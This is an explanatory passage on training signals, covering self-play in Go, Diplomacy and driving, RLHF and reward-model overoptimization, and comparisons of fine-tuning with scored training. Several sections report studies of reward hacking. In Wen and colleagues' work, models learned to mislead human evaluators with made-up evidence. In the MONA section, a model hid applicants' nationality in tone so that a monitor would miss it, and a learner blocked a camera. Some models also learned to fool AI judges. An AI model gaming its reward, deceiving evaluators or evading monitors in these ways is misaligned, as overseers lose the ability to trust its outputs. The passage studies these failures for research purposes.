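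The middle term is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search as the teacher. The procedure is close to DAgger, except that this teacher is the learner plus some lookahead, so it improves whenever the learner does. The teacher was also much stronger than the learner alone. Without search, the 40-day network had a rating of 3,055, over 2,100 points below the full program.

No human had to label anything, but generating the labels took a great deal of computation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the three-day run contained about a billion moves and 1.6 trillion simulations. At 0.4 seconds per move, a single machine playing one game at a time would have needed about 12 years.

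Self-play also kept the results informative, because even a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself. Zero therefore avoided a long early phase of almost constant failure.

### Old openings, new openings and chess lessons

Zero's style changed over the three days, partly in the way a human learner's does. After three hours it played greedily to capture stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It also discovered five corner sequences that professionals commonly play. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was a well-known invasion, but it later switched to a variation that was new to human players. It learned ladders, which are chases across the board, surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

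Its successor AlphaZero learned chess the same way. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the network came to represent many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

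The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected. Each candidate concept had to pass two filters, and most failed one of them. Examples of the concept had to help an earlier, weaker version of the network find the right moves in new positions, and the concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

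Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they got 13 of 52 right before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later.

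The concepts may not account for all of the improvement. Answers counted as right if they matched AlphaZero's move, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero games. A grandmaster may simply start looking for strange moves after seeing a dozen strange solutions. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair. The queen sacrifice is more persuasive than the totals because a chess player can check it.

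### Diplomacy: strong play that others don't understand

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable versions of self-play converge to a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the game is balanced. The learner therefore doesn't need to know how people play. This guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and hardly anyone can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can cooperate only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. In a two-player variant, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after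 a correction for luck.

In the full game, one program played against six copies of another, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Self-play program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
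| Self-play program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Copies of DORA easily beat a single player of another kind, but DORA did worse than average when it was the only copy in the game, even among programs trained by the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to conventions. When two players want to attack a third, one has to move in and the other has to support exactly that move, but it may not matter who does which. Each training run can settle on its own convention, and a player who expects a different one gets no help.

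Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then tested this in 200 games with 62 human participants, each game with one program and six humans. DORA scored 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. Its score was close to an equal one-seventh share, so DORA was a mediocre player among humans.

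A new program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but a KL penalty like the one for language models kept it close to a policy cloned from human games. A heavy penalty produces human-like play, while a light one produces play aimed mostly at scoring points. During planning, Diplodocus modelled the players as a mixture of both types, but it chose its own moves with a light penalty. Its best version scored 27% and ranked first, although the margins of error are too wide to say that it was better than the best humans. Imitation alone was not enough either. In a separate contest among programs, an older one that only imitated humans scored 6%, against 28% for the same version of Diplodocus.

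### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

Cooperation can't explain failures in Go, where ideal self-play should in theory produce an unbeatable strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how close KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had come to that ideal. KataGo learned by self-play with a search much like Zero's.

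Researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary on games against it, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat that KataGo fails to detect in time.

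The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo increased its search to 10 million positions per move. Human experts can learn the attack and use it without a computer, and it also works on other superhuman Go programs. Versions of KataGo with extra training against the attack still had the underlying weakness.

A likely explanation is that two good players seldom produce such rings, so KataGo learned little about them from self-play. If so, KataGo, like the cloned driver, failed in situations that were rare or missing in its training data, although that data came from its own games instead of a teacher. The experiment doesn't show that a program trained on human games would have done any better.

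### Driving with records, a score, or both

Unlike Go, driving has plentiful human demonstrations but no exact rule for scoring a drive. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at the self-driving car company Waymo, found that 30 million examples were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex driving. They altered the recorded drives to create collisions and departures from the road, and added penalties for these events to the imitation loss. The resulting model was robust enough to drive a real car.

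Four years later, Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with simple rewards to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. The team sorted its test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. A score is likely to help most in these scenarios, because recordings of good human drivers contain few near-disasters. The reduction is relative, so many failures may remain.

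In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used no human recordings to train Gigaflow, a single policy that controls cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It learned in a huge number of parallel simulations, where copies of the policy shared the road. Each copy received different settings in its input, so that one network could produce a variety of road users. *SPACeR* (2025) credits Gigaflow with showing that self-play at this scale can produce robust driving, but names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads.

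*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on a later attempt, which used ideas from Gigaflow to train policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In the team's constructed scenarios, the policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions. But they fell short of Gigaflow on two simulated driving benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. The last fault looks a lot like DORA's, since a policy trained only with copies of itself can learn to drive as if everyone else will make way as it would.

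The remedy also resembles the one in Diplomacy. *SPACeR* keeps self-play but adds a reward for behaving like a model of human driving. Its drivers were competitive with the best imitation methods.

### What cheap simulation and an exact score contributed

The games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would have taken about 560 years if played one after another at one hour each. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that self-play for driving also needs billions of steps, which only a fast simulator can supply. An advantage of self-play is that the simulated cars get into many dangerous situations that rarely occur in human recordings. Training takes more resources when the policy has to work from camera-like images, so that project switched from reinforcement learning to a version of DAgger to learn more from each step.

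A Go simulator also reproduces the game exactly, so a search can work out the consequences of a move and turn them into training targets. A driving simulator relies on assumptions about what a pedestrian will do. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics, goals and rewards, whereas Gigaflow used the same motion model for all of them. This may make the traffic more realistic, but its pedestrians still learn from rewards the designers chose rather than from observing people.

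The score is even harder to carry over. Even in Go, DeepMind had to train with a special computer scoring rule, because human scoring is not well defined for some unfinished games. That rule can give a different result from human scoring, and another of Wang and colleagues' adversaries exploited the difference. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into ending the game early. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but under the computer rule they made KataGo lose the territory and the game. The attack worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search, and training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

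Someone designing a reward for driving has to decide how much a minute's delay counts against a slightly higher risk of a crash, and the Tartu policies show how a learner can exploit a mistake in such a reward. Medicine is even less like Go than driving is, because a treatment may take months to show results, no doctor can replay the same patient's case 1,600 times, and a score such as survival leaves out much of what patients care about.

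## Experiments with human judgements as the signal

The rules of Go determine exactly who won. No such rules determine whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful, but people can usually tell which of two summaries or answers they prefer. Since 2017, researchers have turned these choices into scores and trained systems on them. Their experiments show that surprisingly few choices can be enough to train a system, and how the resulting scores go wrong.

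### From comparisons to a score

Statisticians call the formula given earlier for a person's choice between two responses the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings use the same idea. If a person preferred attempt $w$ to attempt $l$, and the reward model gives them the scores $r(w)$ and $r(l)$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(w)-r(l))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that people choose A 62% of the time. The person hired to compare them chooses B. The loss is $-\log 0.38 \approx 0.97$, and training raises B's score and lowers A's, each in proportion to 0.62, the probability the model gave to A. With a step size of 0.5, A drops to 0.89 and B rises to 1.01, and the model now gives B a 53% chance of being chosen. If the person had chosen A, each score would have moved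 by only 0.19, because the model had given B a probability of only 0.38.

In a real network, all the scores depend on shared weights, so changing the scores of two summaries also changes the scores of others. This allows the reward model to score summaries that nobody has compared, though it may be wrong about them. Developers then train the policy on these scores, usually with the KL penalty described earlier.

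### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the real score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, so that a careless click would not distort the scores much.

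| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | As good or better on some games, worse on others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

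No scoring function existed for the last three tasks. The backflip took less than an hour of human time.

Training on human choices sometimes worked better than training on the game's points. A learner that tries things at random in Enduro rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns points. The labellers preferred clips in which it made some progress towards overtaking, and this gave it something to learn from. But in Q\*bert, a learner trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

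The labellers judged less than 1% of what the learners did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, or five hours at the US minimum wage, and that the computation cost about $25. Without a reward model, someone would have had to judge thousands of hours of play.

People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When they compared only clips from the beginning, the reward model had to score later behaviour that no labeller had seen. In Pong, this sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, which led to very long rallies. A cloned driver has much the same problem when it meets situations that its teacher never recorded.

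### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models. They first trained the models to imitate short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them and trained the policy on its scores.

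Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the authors, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter model and its imitation-only counterpart. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time.

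A model that copied the Reddit authors perfectly would win against them about half the time. Training on judgements therefore made the model better than the people who had supplied its demonstrations. The experiment does not show that an hour of comparing teaches more than an hour of demonstrating, because the demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid and closely supervised work. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test against an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations but could not collect them because of the time and cost. The larger model also required about 320 GPU-days of computation.

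Their reward model was sensitive to important details. Given a summary and a version with the people's roles swapped, it chose the original 97% of the time. But it favoured longer summaries more than people did. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, the model preferred the edited version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

### What comparisons added to demonstrations

In a later OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues moved from summaries to whatever customers asked a language model to do. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to some 33,000, with four to nine responses in each ranking. Ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons, but these overlap so much that the team had to treat each ranking as one training example to prevent overfitting.

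Labellers preferred the final model, InstructGPT, to its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time, and to a version trained only on the demonstrations about 73% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

InstructGPT learned from the demonstrations first and the comparisons afterwards, so the 73% measures what the comparisons added to the demonstrations, not what they would have achieved alone. Training on the scores also took more computation, 60 petaflop/s-days (days of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second) compared with 4.9 for training on the demonstrations. Both were small next to the 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

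The labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, so the signal was noisy. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labellers who had, so the preference was not limited to the people whose judgements trained the model.

When a user asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before adding that there was no hard evidence for any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told the labellers to reward humility. They attribute its acceptance of the question's false premise to a lack of such questions in the training data.

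### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a policy's score can keep rising after the quality of its responses has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

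They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The first term is the real improvement, and the second is the damage from over-optimisation, which grows faster.

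For illustration, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. The KL divergence for this method is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. With more responses the gold score falls, and at $d = 5$ the entire gain is gone. The researchers chose the first formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

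Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise sooner. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, and its effect was much like stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

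The fall in quality must come from errors in the reward model other than random noise, such as errors that grow as responses become less like those in its training data. Suppose the proxy score were just true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise followed bell curves with the same spread. A response that scored 2 points above average would then be, on average, 1 point better than average. Half the apparent gain would be noise, but responses with higher scores would still be better on average.

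The gold model is an artificial judge, but Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same pattern with human labellers. Summaries improved with light optimisation against an earlier version of their reward model but got worse with heavy optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons, and uses GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

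More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by about 40%. The formula also suggests how far to train: letting $K$ grow faster than $\log M$ risks over-optimisation and gains nothing.

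The formula fitted the results closely, but a plain logarithm fitted some of them about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and no people took part.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In Gao's experiments the gold model defined quality, so a policy could exploit errors only in the proxy. Real evaluators also make mistakes, and a policy may learn to exploit those too.

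*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could write and run tests.

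The reward for the questions came from two reward models fitted to human judgements. One used judgements of similar arguments, and the other used general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. There were too few human judgements of the programs to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

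| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

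The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. The wrong outputs had become harder to catch. On the questions, the original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments supported one answer throughout and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test.

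As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators given more than three minutes for a long passage would probably catch more errors. But labellers who produce training data often work quickly too, and a developer who spot-checks a few answers can make the same mistakes. Flattery is another way to win approval without being right, and it has appeared in a released model.

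### Approving the plan instead of rewarding the result

An evaluator who misses an error in a single answer may be even less likely to catch one in a plan of many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later in the attempt. If an early action makes a later check easier to cheat, that action gets credit even if nobody understands its purpose.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed this credit. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the learner maximises only

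$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how things turn out. The learner can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

The researchers built three test environments, each with a way to cheat that takes more than one step.

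- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model writes test cases for a programming problem, and another model checks that they are valid. It then writes code and earns a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote valid but very easy tests, for example ones that all had the same correct output. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not seen. With MONA its reward was lower and its code was better.
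- **Loan applications.** A model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision perfectly, while the best legitimate clue is right 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never objected. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
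- **A camera and two blocks.** A learner on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it sees this happen. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner put one block in front of the camera and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA it pushed in one block, as intended.

In the two language-model tasks, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps, so the experiments isolate that effect well. But those tasks have only two steps each, and the third task is a toy problem.

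The approval must not depend on results. In one version of the loan task it did, because a fixed copy of the model finished each attempt and the resulting reward served as the approval. The learner soon found a tone that influenced the copy's decisions, and nationality affected the outcome again.

MONA makes it hard for an agent to learn good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Experts first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a blunder, so an overseer would very probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Losing it would have no benefit in Go, where the score measures success exactly. When the score is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands might be brilliant or might be exploiting the flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA can still do better than imitation, because an overseer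 can recognise a good step without being able to produce it.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. A learner could also win approval with a persuasive but wrong argument, as in Wen's experiments. The researchers proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

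### AI judges and written rubrics

People cannot judge every step of every attempt in a large training run, so developers often have a language model do it. Many also give the model a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task. If a rubric for a medical question has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and last gets 7 of 10 points, and its reward could be 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no automatic check.

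AI judges agree with people fairly well on concrete criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge that supplied the training reward agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 criteria. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the judge agreed with legal experts 79.4% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and ranges from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 in the first paper and 0.59 in the second.

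Medicine has the largest set of human grades. In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians judged whether responses met 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 77% of their grades were passes and that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A model judge that passed everything would therefore agree with 77% of the grades. Researchers instead use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. Such a judge would score about 0.44 on this measure. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a score of 0.707 for GPT-4.1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 and 0.74 against two groups of physicians on a separate Chinese benchmark.

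AI judges agree less with people when the criteria are more subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how five AI judges and three people assessed answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answer, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the level of agreement among the people themselves. On two criteria that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66%.

AI judges that agree with each other may still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI judges and three people rate legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the AI judges' agreement with each other was 0.41, where 1 is perfect, while the people's was 0.09. Each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33, though the people disagreed so much that there was hardly a human standard to match. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026),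 a model rewrote the criteria on which a panel of five judges disagreed most. Over 129,770 requests, this produced no detectable improvement in the panel's agreement with human experts.

An AI judge is faster and cheaper than a person, but it can need many requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a separate request for each criterion, which came to 41,180 requests for 3,474 answers. At the median of 12 criteria per answer, scoring eight attempts at one task would take 96 requests. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that checking several criteria in one request saves computation but loses accuracy. A majority vote over repeated judgements helps, but each extra vote helps less than the one before.

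Voting can only remove some kinds of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Averaging repeated judgements reduces the noise but leaves the bias, which a policy can learn to exploit. Judges may favour long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to meet the criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that they can also favour text written by the same model as the judge, and that the order of two responses can affect their choice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models in training began to add long evaluations of their own work, which fooled the judge.

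*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an experiment much like Gao's, with one judge for training and a stronger one to check the results. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers by the stronger judge's standard. Ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step made it harder for them to do this. The method worked best with 30% to 50% of the criteria left out, and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on a set of research questions. The stronger judge is also a language model, so the experiment would not detect a policy that exploits a bias both judges share.

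## Experiments on language models: demonstrations, scores and teacher grading compared

Two published language models usually differ in size, pretraining and data as well as in their training signal, so it is hard to tell what effect the signal had by comparing them. A fairer test is to start several training runs from the same model and change only the training signal. Researchers have mostly done this with mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

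### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on a card game under one rule and tested it under another. The player gets four cards and must combine their numbers, using each once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt included the rule each time. With a king, a 6 and two 4s, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 works under the training rule, but under the test rule the player needs something like 4 × (13 − 6) − 4.

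The second task was to follow written directions through city streets. In training, the model chose compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to choose turns such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, the researchers also tested the model under the same rule with different images, using red cards instead of black ones and other cities instead of New York.

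The researchers first trained the model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, with supervised fine-tuning. They then continued supervised fine-tuning in one run and trained on scores in another. For the rule changes, they gave both runs equal computation.

| Test | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Scored training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
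| Streets as text, new rule | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets as images, new rule | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The street results under a new rule are the share of single steps that were right.)

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the model kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for left or right. Neither training run included a second rule, so the scored run had no advantage in this respect. Demonstrations under several rules might have taught the supervised model to follow the rule in the prompt, but the experiment didn't include any.

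The paper's title overstates some of these results. After scored training, the model still failed 85% of the card games under the new rule. The gain also depended on letting the model revise its answers after seeing the checker's messages. Scored training added 6.0 points under the new rule with up to ten checks per game, but only 0.5 with a single check.

Scored training also needed supervised training first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer, and every run failed. But when Chu and colleagues started from a checkpoint with so much supervised training that it had overfitted to the training rule, scored training could not restore its performance under the new rule.

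### Forgetting old abilities

A model that learns a new task can get worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much forgetting each kind of training causes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For training on scores, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail score and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

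Lighter training makes a model forget less but also learn less, so comparing a single run of each method could mislead. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with varied settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new task improved, performance on the old tasks hardly changed with scored training but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss on the old ones.

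The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers had moved on the *new* task, measured as the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on that task's prompts. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. In the image network, the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%.

The image network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, both "4" and "8" were correct. Scored training let the network keep whichever correct answers it already tended to give, while the supervised labels forced an arbitrary choice among them.

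Suppose a model answers A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and only B and C are correct. Removing A while keeping the ratio of B to C gives 80% B and 20% C, at a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the original model. Training on demonstrations whose answer is always C leads to 100% C, at a divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, with no gain in accuracy over the first option. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training on a pass-or-fail score ends at the fully correct policy closest to the original, even without a KL penalty.

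If this explanation is right, a model should forget little in supervised training when the labels are close to its own answers. In the image task, the researchers could calculate the closest correct labels, and a model trained on those forgot even less than one trained with scores. Supervised training on the outputs of a score-trained model also gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting others. Forgetting therefore seems to depend much more on which answers a model learns than on the training formula. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and nobody has explained why a shift on one task damages performance on others.

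### Training on one's own successes

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require a teacher. A developer can sample attempts from the model, keep those that pass a check, and train on them with the ordinary prediction loss. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this method with three others on the chemistry questions.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own fresh attempts | Training on successes | GRPO |
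| Answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers |

Both methods in the top row forgot little, and both in the bottom row forgot much more. Wrong answers made little difference to forgetting. This is one task and one small model, but the mathematics makes the likeness between the two methods in the top row unsurprising. Training on fresh successes is the basic policy gradient with a score of 1 or 0 and no baseline, and a baseline doesn't change the expected direction of the update. (This does not hold for stored successes from an older version of the model.)

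Failed attempts do change how each update is distributed. GRPO, as the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets it out, gives attempt $i$ in a group the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r$ stands for the scores in the group and std for their standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, as much as all seven successes together. Training on successes alone would discard that failure, the only record of the mistake the model still makes. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the weights are reversed, and keeping only the success loses less. Failures are therefore most useful when a model is already fairly reliable.

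When all eight attempts succeed, GRPO makes no update, but training on successes still pushes the model towards whichever right answers it happened to sample, which can gradually make its answers less varied.

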